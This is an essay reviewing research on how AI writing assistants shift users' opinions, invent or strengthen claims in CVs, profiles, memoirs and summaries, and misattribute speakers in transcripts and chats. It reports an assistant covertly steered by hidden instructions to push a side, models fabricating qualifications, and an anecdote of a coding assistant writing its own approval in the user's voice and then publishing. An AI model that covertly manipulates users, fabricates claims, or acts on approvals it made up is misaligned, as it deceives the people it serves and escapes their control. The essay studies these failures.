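In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test with a language model. They had 1,506 people in the United States write at least five sentences in reply to an online post asking whether social media is good for society. Of these people, 507 wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that suggested how to continue the text whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

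The assistant had hidden instructions to explain why social media is good (508 participants) or bad (491 participants). At first it tended to stop supporting its assigned side when a writer argued strongly for the other, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. In the final version, 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported the assigned side.

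The researchers then had 500 other people judge the posts sentence by sentence. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media was bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was good, and those with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it was bad.

Convenience explains part of the assistant's influence. Participants were paid, so they had a motive to accept its suggestions and finish early, and its slant was strongest in the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the slant was still about half as strong among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole. The rest mixed their own words with the assistant's.

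The participants' opinions also changed, though less than their posts did. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction, and each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had believed before the discussion, because asking beforehand might have made them feel committed to an answer. These answers also varied with the assistant, by 14% of a standard deviation. The researchers had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been similar. The most likely explanation is that some people had come to believe they had always held their new opinion. The effect is small, but it could lead someone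 to sign "I have always thought social media does harm" in good faith when it is false.

Only between a fifth and a third of participants thought that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Among those whose own opinion it opposed, 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those it agreed with. Many participants could therefore have honestly but wrongly signed the declaration proposed in England that no AI tool had "influenced" their text.

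### A larger test, and warnings that failed

The earlier study covered only one topic and one model, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. An overlapping team then ran two experiments on 2,582 people, after publishing their analysis plan. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues report that people's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position.

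*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments in more detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. A third group saw the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before writing without help, and the list had less effect.

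The comparison with the list suggests that new information isn't the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that the assistant worked partly by getting people to put the views it suggested into their own writing, which is close to what Janis and King found with improvised speeches. But the timing also differed. People saw the list once, before they started writing, whereas the assistant offered arguments at every pause and could fit them to the sentence in progress.

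About 30% of the participants accepted none of the suggestions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that these people moved towards the assistant's position too. The lead researcher, Sterling Williams-Ceci, was more ambiguous, telling Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That could mean that these people moved as a group, or only that the overall result held with them included. A shift in this group would be striking, because in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. It would also mean that a signer can reject all of an assistant's suggestions and still move towards its opinion.

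In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the main gap in the 2023 design by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how far each person moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant, now using GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who used it moved from their earlier answers towards its side, while people who wrote alone did not move.

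The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others right after. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings worked much better in the research on witnesses. One of the many differences between the two sets of experiments may explain why. A witness who learns that someone gave them false details can check their memory of the film, but a writer who learns that the assistant was biased has to work out what they would have thought without it, and may have no memory to check. After a warning, Maria could probably strike out the detail about the distracted driver, because she knows she was looking at her phone. It would be harder for her to decide whether, without the assistant, she would have thought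 the van was speeding.

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of notice in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. They showed some of their 149 Indian and American participants a chart of how an AI had answered questions about trust, security, religion and social issues. People who saw the chart took about 20% less of their essays from the assistant. The experiment did not measure whether their opinions also moved less. They may not have, since opinions shifted in Williams-Ceci's experiment even among people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions.

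### How writers handle suggestions

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, then immediately played back each session and asked what the writer had been thinking when a suggestion appeared.

Most of the writers started by drawing on their own lives. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, another of a wife who had lost friends over politics. When they paused to form a sentence, the assistant suggested one within a second or two. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said of that moment, because they were reading instead. After that, the writers mostly judged whether they agreed with a suggestion, which takes less effort than remembering something and putting it into words.

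Some writers accepted suggestions simply because they didn't disagree with them. One accepted sentences because they "didn't contradict" what they had been about to write. Another had planned to stress the benefits of social media but used the assistant's points about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Writers often reworded what they accepted or added an example, but kept the underlying idea. Those who disliked a suggestion sometimes spent their next sentence arguing against it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about. This may explain how the assistant can influence people who accept none of its suggestions.

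Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues recorded in 2023, of which 462 involved no AI. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or bullying, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were about four times as high. The odds were still 1.65 times as high in the words that writers typed themselves. Some of this association arose because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about bullying would get suggestions about bullying. Comparing the groups is more reliable, because writers were randomly assigned their assistant. The critical assistant's group wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and the favourable assistant's group wrote more about global connections. The median writer with an assistant took about a quarter of the post from it and saved only about 24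 seconds.

The writers felt in control throughout. They could reject or change any sentence, and one who noticed drifting from a neutral position was untroubled because it was always possible to take it back. But they couldn't control which ideas the assistant suggested. Maria is in the same position when she approves a draft line by line. She may find every line acceptable, and the draft as a whole may still be about the driver's failings when her own account was mostly about the cyclist.

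### Ownership and recall

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues report two studies, of 30 and 96 people, who produced postcards with varying amounts of AI help. People generally did not feel that they owned text the AI had generated, yet they tended not to name the AI as an author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. When they believed that the ghostwriter was human, they were more willing to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter, but they still seldom credited the ghostwriter.

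It matters little who wrote a postcard, and not mentioning the AI may be no more deceptive than not mentioning the shop that printed the card. The finding about influence is more useful. The writers in Bhat's study shortened and personalised the assistant's sentences but kept its ideas, and such editing probably makes a text feel like one's own. If Maria changes "The driver appeared distracted" to "The driver looked like he wasn't paying attention", the sentence will feel more like hers, though she will know no more about the driver than before.

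In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues tested whether people remember essays they wrote with AI. Fifty-four people wrote short timed essays, a third with ChatGPT, a third with a search engine and a third with no tools. After the first session, the researchers asked them to quote a sentence from their essay. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of 18 could not do it correctly, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users were also less likely to claim full ownership of their essays.

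The paper became famous for its recordings of brain activity. Critics, including Stankovic and colleagues in a published comment, have faulted that work for its small sample, its analysis and inconsistent reporting. The recall result is simpler but also comes from a small sample, 18 people per group, and the gap narrowed in later sessions, when participants could expect the question. Quoting a sentence word for word is also a narrow test, because people who pasted in a paragraph might remember what it claimed even if they can't recite wording they never composed.

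Forgetting part of a statement can cause trouble for the person who signed it. If Maria forgets the sentence about the driver altogether, her memory of the accident may be unaffected, but she will contradict her own statement when a lawyer asks about it. If she forgets the wording but remembers the idea, she may mistake it for something she saw, as research on source monitoring would predict. She would be unable to quote the sentence in either case, so Kosmyna's question about quotations can't distinguish between them.

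### How far the findings reach

The researchers made their assistants one-sided to find out what such a tool could do. An ordinary assistant also has leanings, but they are usually weaker and less consistent, so its effect in a single session is probably smaller. However, people use these tools every day, while the experiments covered one sitting, with the final survey soon afterwards. They don't show whether the shifts in opinion last a month, or whether small ones add up over a year.

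The topics were also matters of opinion, and a signer can honestly adopt an opinion that began with the drafter. But sometimes the reader wants to know what the signer thought before the assistant got involved, as with a victim's statement about the effects of a crime or a manager's reference for a former employee. Such a text can be sincere when the person signs it and still be poor evidence of what they thought earlier.

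People may be more careful with claims of fact than with opinions. One of Bhat's writers rejected a suggestion, saying "I don't have any personal experience of that", and another rejected one because it described something they hadn't experienced. Writers can evidently check whether a suggestion matches their experience as well as whether they agree with it, and a witness has more reason to do so than someone posting about social media. But two others said that after several good suggestions they began to press tab without reading to the end of the sentence, so a witness who checks carefully at first may stop doing so later in the statement.

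AI can also influence people's judgements about what is in plain view. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it about a third of the time when the AI disagreed. The experiment involved no writing, and some participants may reasonably have thought the AI was better at the task. But "The driver looked distracted", "He seemed drunk" and "She was driving too fast" are similar judgements, partly observation and partly interpretation, and the opinion experiments are most relevant to claims like these.

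University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment that comes closer to testing factual statements. Participants read the résumés of two job candidates, then wrote evaluations from memory while an AI assistant suggested phrases such as "analytical and logical approach". A researcher could adapt the experiment to factual statements by asking participants afterwards which of the suggested qualities had been in the résumés.

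The findings apply least well to a draft that the signer accepts whole, because everyone in the autocomplete experiments was composing something, even if only by choosing what to keep. Janis and King's students changed their opinions less when they read out a prepared text, and Williams-Ceci's participants changed theirs less after reading a list. Maria's opinions may therefore be safer if she signs a finished draft than if she spends an hour improving it, but the statement itself is no safer, because everything the assistant added stays in. One in ten writers in the 2023 experiment let the model produce more than three-quarters of their post, but people who already agreed with the model accepted more from it, so their later opinions are weak evidence of what accepting a draft does.

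The researchers could detect the shift in the second Williams-Ceci experiment only because they had asked people for their opinions weeks earlier. Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the idea began with him. If Maria had texted a friend on the evening of the accident that she had no idea how fast the van was going, that message would be better evidence of her opinion than anything she signed later.

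## Tests of what models add to a person's account or change in it

Researchers also measure what a model changes by comparing a text written before the AI was involved with the version the model returns. Some changes affect only the wording. If a job applicant writes "I gave my manager a hand with the budget" and the model returns "I assisted my manager with the budget", the applicant is still vouching for the same thing. But if the applicant writes "I helped manage the budget" and the model returns "I managed the budget", the claim has changed, although the edit is small. Some tests can't distinguish between these two kinds of change.

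### Student essays revised by AI

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models revise the same essays. University students wrote 86 essays about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts, usually with the expert's comments, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tried five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas.

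They measured changes in meaning with sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers that work like coordinates. Texts with similar meanings should end up close together, so the distance between an essay's positions before and after revision indicates how much its meaning changed. Comparing the directions of these shifts shows whether different essays changed in the same way.

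The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances on the map in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, to an area that contained no student essays. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and tended to replace arguments from personal experience with logic and statistics. The same changes would do more damage to a witness statement, which consists largely of personal experience.

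Embeddings reflect style as well as claims. A formal rewrite can move an essay's embedding a long way without changing anything the essay asserts, and reversing a comparison may hardly move it. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude dropped "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which roughly reverses the student's reason in much the same vocabulary.

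The instructions also matter more than the paper's summary suggests. The prompt for "minimal" edits asked the models to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so it's unsurprising that they changed a lot. Grammar corrections moved the essays much less. On one embedding model's scale, GPT-5 mini's shift was 0.051 for grammar and at least 0.240 for "minimal" edits. The expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as style, also increased the changes. On another embedding model's scale, GPT-5 mini's shift for grammar was 0.013 without the comments and 0.042 with them. Some of the apparent overreach in grammar correction may therefore have come from the models trying to follow the expert's advice. Asking only for grammar corrections seems much safer than asking for a rewrite, though the reversed comparison shows that a signer still has to check the result.

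### The trial with 100 writers

In the same paper, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 had the model write little or none of their text, and their essays resembled those of people who wrote alone. The other 27 relied on it heavily. They rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as those who wrote alone.

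The heavy users' essays were also more often neutral. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral, and the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the 27 heavy users than among the 45 people who wrote alone. For example, if 30% of the essays written alone had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would have been about 51%. The paper's abstract describes this as a nearly 70% increase in neutral essays, but its introduction refers to a 70% change in stance, which could be misread as meaning that 70% of the writers abandoned their position.

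Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-written essays failed to convey what people thought. That may be right, but the questionnaire before the task asked about writing and AI, not about money and happiness. People without a firm opinion may also have been more willing to let the model write, and the random assignment doesn't rule this out because the heavy users chose to use it that much.

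The paper's third study, on signed opinions in professional use, compares 18,000 peer reviews from a 2026 machine-learning conference. The reviews cover 9,000 papers, each with one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to AI. The AI reviews were less likely to discuss whether a paper was clear and more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce its results. Their scores were also 0.3 points higher on average (4.43 against 4.13), though the abstract gives the difference as a full point.

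### Inventions in CVs, profiles and memoirs

CVs are better for measuring invention because the researcher can check the new version against a full list of the applicant's claims. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite ten fictional CVs for particular job advertisements. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, then checked the rewrites for invented claims, inflated claims and lost qualifiers such as "basic". In a test on 20 CVs, Gemini correctly classified 18 as having or not having at least one of these faults.

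| How the CV was rewritten | CVs with at least one fault | Average faults per CV |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, ordinary instructions | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Sonnet 4.6, strict rules against additions | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Sonnet 4.6, ordinary instructions, then human review | 75.0% | 2.82 |
| Claude Fable 5, ordinary instructions | 90.0% | 4.65 |

Over half of the faults under ordinary instructions were entirely new claims. The fictional CVs had no names, and Sonnet made up a name in 6 of 60 cases. Takano had also given each advertisement a requirement that the applicant didn't meet. Of the CVs that went to human review, 47% claimed to meet the requirement before the reviewer saw them.

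*Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) reports an average of 2.48 faults per CV with GPT-4.1 nano, 4.44 with Llama 3.1 8B and 5.36 with GPT-4o mini. These are small models, and the job advertisements were designed to elicit faults. Most of the faults involved cloud computing services that the applicant hadn't mentioned. In one case, a model changed experience with Amazon's data tools to experience with Microsoft's. These averages aren't comparable with Takano's results because the detection software looked for only a few kinds of fault and would have missed, for instance, an invented sales figure.

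In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a fictional user and asked for texts such as a dating profile and a letter of recommendation. On average across all tasks, 41.6% of the claims about the user had no adequate basis, and the rate ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. It was 28.5% for dating profiles and 48.2% for letters of recommendation. The standard was lenient, because the researchers accepted any claim that was one common-sense step away from the facts. Only 34% of the claims in the dating profiles and 12% of those in the letters restated what the user had said.

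The most extreme result comes from *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026), which examined 366 short first-person entries that ChatGPT models had drafted about Renze's life in 2025. The models had received a template, two example entries and a quotation for each day, but not Renze's writings or records. An AI auditor could confirm the central scene in only 12 entries. It found that 19 contradicted the record, and the memoir also included children Renze doesn't have. Most of the other scenes combined unconfirmed details with real employers and places. Many of these scenes may be invented, but some could have happened without leaving a record.

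When Renze repeated the task for 60 of the days with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the raters could confirm none of the scenes. With relevant extracts from Renze's writings and an instruction to use only what they supported, GPT-5.4 produced 10 scenes that the raters could confirm. The test covers one person's life, and AI did nearly all the checking, so the exact rates may not apply to anyone else. The comparison still suggests that a fuller account helps but doesn't stop a model from adding scenes.

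There is much less evidence about complaints and witness statements. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), a model wrote complaint letters in the voice of the person who had filmed a video, for example of a car crash. Legal experts assessed how well the letters dealt with the law, not whether they added anything to what the video showed. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that a model could make two police officers' similar statements almost identical, so that a defence lawyer could suggest they had colluded. The risk is plausible, but the warning is based on analysis, not on a measurement of how often this happens.

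The closest figures come from reports on the contents of mobile phones, though these reports aren't written in the first person. In one case in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), the rules allowed the models to report no facts, but they still produced 65 claims, only 8 of which had support. They tended to treat files and timestamps as evidence of things the data couldn't establish, such as who had used the phone or what that person intended. Maria's assistant made the same kind of inference about the collision.

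### Lost doubts and broader claims

It is easier to study how models strengthen claims than how they invent them, because any hedged sentence can serve as a test. Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase single sentences. The models made sentences sound more or less certain in 37.5% to 64% of scientific findings and about 24% to 38% of sentences from radiology reports. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which matters to anyone who asks for repeated rewrites.

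How certain a sentence sounds depends partly on the reader. The human judges in that study agreed with each other only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain. The AI judge that produced the rates matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, but a signer and an investigator could still disagree about whether a particular change matters.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied a different kind of strengthening, in which a summary's conclusions are broader than the original's. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. A summary might drop a limit on who the finding applied to, change "was" to "is", or turn a result into a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on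 the model and prompt, while the Claude models did so in no more than 20%. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in experts' summaries of the same articles.

Some of those changes would be harmless in a personal account, but others resemble changes that could damage one. For example, a tenant may tell a model "The boiler failed twice in March" and get a complaint that reads "The boiler fails regularly". A landlord with repair records could easily disprove the second sentence and then cast doubt on the first.

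Models can also drop the source of a claim, which is a first step towards attributing it to the wrong person. According to *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), AI-written crisis reports named the organisation behind the information less often than professionals' reports did, even where the AI reports looked about as complete.

Newer models are not consistently better. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, which ended in March 2025, the newer models generally overgeneralised more than the older ones. Belem and colleagues found that larger Claude models preserved certainty better when rewriting findings as news. Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty in 74.8% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 55.7%. But they differed little on radiology sentences, and the largest GPT-5.4 model did no better than the smallest on the news task. The clearest improvement is in Takano's CVs, where Claude Fable 5 invented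 no names and claimed the planted requirement in only 10.5% of cases, though it still averaged more than four faults per CV.

### Why models fill the gaps

Four steps could have led the model to invent the driver in Maria's statement. This kind of statement has a place for what the driver was doing, and the request for a finished statement makes leaving it blank look like a mistake. Training on ratings favours polished text, and the model keeps writing instead of asking Maria. Researchers have tested the first two steps better than the last two.

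The best evidence about the effect of genre comes from giving a model the same sentence and asking for different kinds of text. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48.1% of scientific findings when it paraphrased them and 74.8% when it rewrote them as news. Habits learned from journalism can't fully explain this, because journalists changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases when they wrote about such findings. Sun and colleagues suggest that genre also explains why models invented achievements in letters of recommendation, since such letters normally contain them. This evidence is weaker, because three casual facts about someone's job and hobbies are also less useful in a reference than in a dating profile.

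In Takano's test, strict rules cut the average number of faults from 6.80 to 0.92 with the same model and the same CVs, so most of the faults were avoidable. But a general request for accuracy can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. Takano's rules may have worked better because they named particular things to avoid, such as upgrading a qualifier, but the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

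There is some evidence that raters reward polish. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators praised Claude's legal drafts for their formatting and their clear, logical narratives. An AI judge in Takano's experiment gave CVs written under ordinary instructions 4.88 out of 5 for fit with the job, against 4.55 for those written under strict rules. The higher-scoring CVs fitted better partly because the model had invented qualifications. Training a model on such scores would reward invention, but it is conjecture that today's models acquired the habit this way. Testing this would require comparing drafts by the same model before and after its training on ratings.

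The failure to ask is also only a partial explanation. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research in which models often answered when they should have abstained because they lacked information, and training them to reason made this worse by 24% on average. That research was about answering questions. The CV and profile tests didn't give the models anyone to ask, so they can't show how many inventions asking the applicant would have prevented.

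Sun's experiment weakens the explanation that models can't distinguish supported claims about a user from guesses. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer and link each item to the evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. The same models then wrote profiles and letters full of unsupported claims. They seem able to detect many of the gaps in the evidence, but asking them for a finished text doesn't make them check for those gaps.

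### The user who wants a stronger case

A defender of these tools could reply that people ask for help because they want their case improved. Someone who pastes in a CV with a job advertisement wants more than proofreading. An unsupported claim may also be true. Takano's applicants were fictional, so none of them could confirm a claim the model had added. Suggesting a certificate could help a real applicant who forgot to mention one, and an applicant who doesn't have it can delete the claim.

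This defence of suggestions is reasonable, but it relies on the user catching the mistakes. Takano's human reviewer compared each draft with a complete list of the applicant's real claims, in a fixed order and in sessions of limited length, and removed every invented name but only 54.5% of the other new claims. Real applicants know their own careers and might do better, though few would check so methodically. The heavy AI users in Abdulhai's trial were satisfied with essays that they said didn't sound like them, so people may not edit a draft even when they notice something wrong with it.

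Deleting words also can't restore what the model left out. If "basic Spanish" has become "Spanish", the applicant has no false word to delete and has to remember that "basic" was there. The reviewer missed nearly half of the lost qualifiers, even with the original claims available.

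## Errors about who said or believed what

A tool that drafts someone's statement from a recording must first identify who is speaking. Suppose a police officer records an interview with Maria at the bus stop while Tom stands beside her and joins in. Software separates and labels the three voices and transcribes the words. A language model then condenses the transcript and rewrites it as Maria's statement. Each step uses the output of the one before, so if the software labels Tom's words as Maria's, they can end up in the statement she signs.

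A statement can attribute a claim to the wrong person without changing any of the words. If Tom says "I saw it jump the light" and the software labels the sentence as Maria's, her statement can repeat the recording word for word and still wrongly make her an eyewitness. Anyone can check the transcript's speaker labels against the audio, but the rewritten statement replaces Maria's label with "I", so readers of the statement alone have no labels to check.

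### Deciding who spoke when

Diarisation means deciding who spoke when in a recording. Researchers score it with the diarisation error rate, which *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) traces to a 2003 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST. They add up the seconds of speech the software missed, noise or silence it marked as speech, and speech it attributed to the wrong person, then divide by the total seconds of speech.

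Suppose Maria's interview contains 600 seconds of speech. The software misses 12 seconds, marks 6 seconds of traffic noise as speech and attributes 42 seconds to the wrong person. The error rate is (12 + 6 + 42) / 600, or 10%.

The error rate counts seconds of speech, regardless of what was said. If the software attributes Tom's sentence "The van jumped the light," which takes about two seconds to say, to Maria and makes no other mistakes, the error rate is only 0.3%, but the most important claim in the case is now credited to her. Software can also merge two people under one label. *Toward accurate speaker inventories for online speaker diarization* (2026) measures this separately by comparing the number of speakers found with the true number. If Tom speaks for 30 seconds in all, merging him with Maria adds only five percentage points to the error rate but attributes everything he said to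 her.

In an interview, software can also attribute the interviewer's questions to the respondent. *Speaker Role and Language Diarization for Analyzing Multilingual Interviews for Language Proficiency* (2026) applies the same formula to roles, counting the interviewer's speech that the software attributes to the respondent and vice versa. If the officer asks "So the van went through on red?" and the software attributes the words to Maria, a model that edits the punctuation can turn the question into her claim.

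The error rate also doesn't measure whether the software's speaker labels are given the right names. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) explains that evaluators count wrong-speaker errors only after matching the labels to the real speakers in the way that produces the fewest errors. A tool could therefore score perfectly and still put Tom's name on Maria's words.

In *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested five systems on 196.6 hours of phone calls, meetings, broadcasts and public events. The best, a commercial service called PyannoteAI, had an error rate of 11.2%, and the best open-source system, DiariZen, had 13.3%. PyannoteAI's rate ranged from 6.6% in English to 14.3% in Spanish. The researchers compared languages, not accents, so these figures are weak evidence of how the systems would handle an English speaker with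 a strong accent.

Recordings with more speakers sometimes had lower error rates. PyannoteAI's rate was 9.9% with two speakers and 6.6% with five or more. Overlapping speech may explain this, since most of the recordings with five or more speakers came from a collection in which people talked over each other 3.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% in the phone calls. Some systems always miss the second voice when speech overlaps, because they assign only one label to each moment.

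Missed speech was the largest source of error overall. The typical gap came from misjudging where a longer stretch of speech began or ended. It lasted about a third of a second, which is long enough to lose a "not".

Noise makes the results much worse. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* reports an error rate of 44.71% on recordings from body-worn cameras, with 23% of speech missed, 14% falsely detected and 7.7% attributed to the wrong person. The comparison with Lanzendörfer's results is rough because the software and recordings differ. The missed speech could easily include the question that prompted an answer, or the words "Tom said".

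### Guessing the speaker from the words

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a language model summarising a meeting can correct or compensate for some errors in the transcript, including errors about who spoke. If the transcript attributes "I was on my phone" to the officer, the rest of the interview makes it fairly obvious that Maria said it. But this kind of repair relies on who would plausibly have said the words, so the model may miss the error if the transcript wrongly attributes "The van jumped the light" to the witness, who would be expected to say something like that.

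Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HEAR Who Said What*, tested how much models rely on plausibility. They gave 20 models that process audio about 2,400 multiple-choice questions on 887 clips, including meetings and everyday conversations. When asked to match a sentence to one of five voices, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 94.1% of the time and GPT-4o's audio version 60.3%.

For some questions, the researchers also made a second version of the clip, replacing the voice in one sentence with a clone of another speaker's. This changed the correct answer but not the words. On questions about which remarks came from the same person, Gemini's score fell from 96.2% to 47.6% with the altered clips, and GPT-4o's fell from 80.0% to 15.7%. The models had evidently got many of the original answers from the words rather than the voices.

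Plausibility is usually a good guide in ordinary conversation, so users will more often see results close to the higher scores. The altered clips are more like cases where someone speaks out of role, such as an officer who describes the accident in order to ask about it. Lee and colleagues improved one model's results by training it to write a transcript with speaker labels before answering, which a person can also check.

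Models make mistakes about speakers even when the transcript is perfect. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 192 summaries by Llama 3.3 70B of typed conversations between a person and an AI assistant. In 24% of the summaries, the model swapped the speakers or put their turns in the wrong order. In 20.8%, it presented something a speaker said as a fact, an error the researchers call viewpoint distortion. Maria's draft left out "Tom said" in the same way. The researchers consider viewpoint distortion acceptable when little depends on it, which seems right for a summary of a chat about recipes.

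These conversations had only two participants, labeled "Human" and "Assistant", so a meeting of six colleagues would probably be harder. But Llama 3.3 is an old model, and a newer one might do better.

Having another model check the summary helps only somewhat. Ramnath and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's success on summaries with and without the error, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 70.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.9% at detecting words attributed to the wrong speaker. GPT-5 scored 78.0% at detecting viewpoint distortion, but Claude scored only 56.8%.

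### The user's words and the assistant's

A typed conversation between Maria and her assistant also has two speakers. Suppose the assistant puts the distracted driver in its first draft, and Maria asks for a shorter version and then a more formal one. By the third draft, the driver has come up several times, but Maria has never mentioned him, and the model has to keep track of that.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test from research on human source monitoring. They gave six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models a series of word pairs. In some pairs the user supplied both words, and in others the model made up the second. When asked about the source right after each pair, the models recognised their own words every time. When asked after a whole block of pairs, without feedback on their answers, they correctly identified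 76.3% of the user's words but only 38.5% of their own. There were only two possible answers, so the models attributed most of their own words to the user.

None of the six models is a leading one today, and a single word gives fewer clues to its source than a sentence about a driver does. Still, this kind of error is the worse one for a signer, because it treats the assistant's inventions as things the signer said.

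Users have reported similar confusion in commercial products, though these anecdotes don't show how often it happens. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's programming assistant to find the five worst errors in an article. It found five typos, then wrote itself a message saying they were intentional and asking it to publish the article, which it did. When Dwyer questioned this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" Young posted a case in which the assistant wrote an approval in the user's voice but accepted the correction when the user denied typing it.

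Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, argues that confusing who said what is a different kind of failure from hallucination. In drafting, the two can make each other worse. If Maria asks "Did I tell you the driver was distracted?", a model that has confused its words with hers may say yes, and she may believe it. Rereading the conversation would be a more reliable way for her to check.

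An assistant can also mistakenly attribute material from elsewhere to the user. In *Claude 3.7 again thinking I'm showing it inofrmation*, a user of the search company Kagi complains that the assistant kept treating results from its own web searches as if the user had provided them. An applicant who pastes in a job advertisement, or a tenant who pastes in a landlord's letter, would not want the assistant to treat the pasted text as their own claims.

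Training can also make models confuse roles. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method for making models less likely to side with the user. As a side effect, the model sometimes replied as if it were a character in the user's story. An extra round of training that favoured replies in an assistant's voice substantially reduced the problem.

### Recording a mistaken belief

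Sometimes a draft has to state a false belief. Suppose a customer complains that a salesperson led them to believe a deposit was refundable, when under the contract it was not. If an assistant reads the contract and changes "I believed the deposit was refundable" to "I understand the deposit was non-refundable", the draft is accurate about the contract but omits what the customer believed when they paid, which the complaint depends on.

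Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a test called KaBLE to find out whether models can separate belief, knowledge and fact, and published results for 24 models in 2025. They started with 1,000 statements on subjects such as history and medicine, half true and half altered to be false. They used these statements in 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. In one task, the user says "I believe that", followed by a statement, and then asks "Do I believe that?", so the correct answer is always yes.

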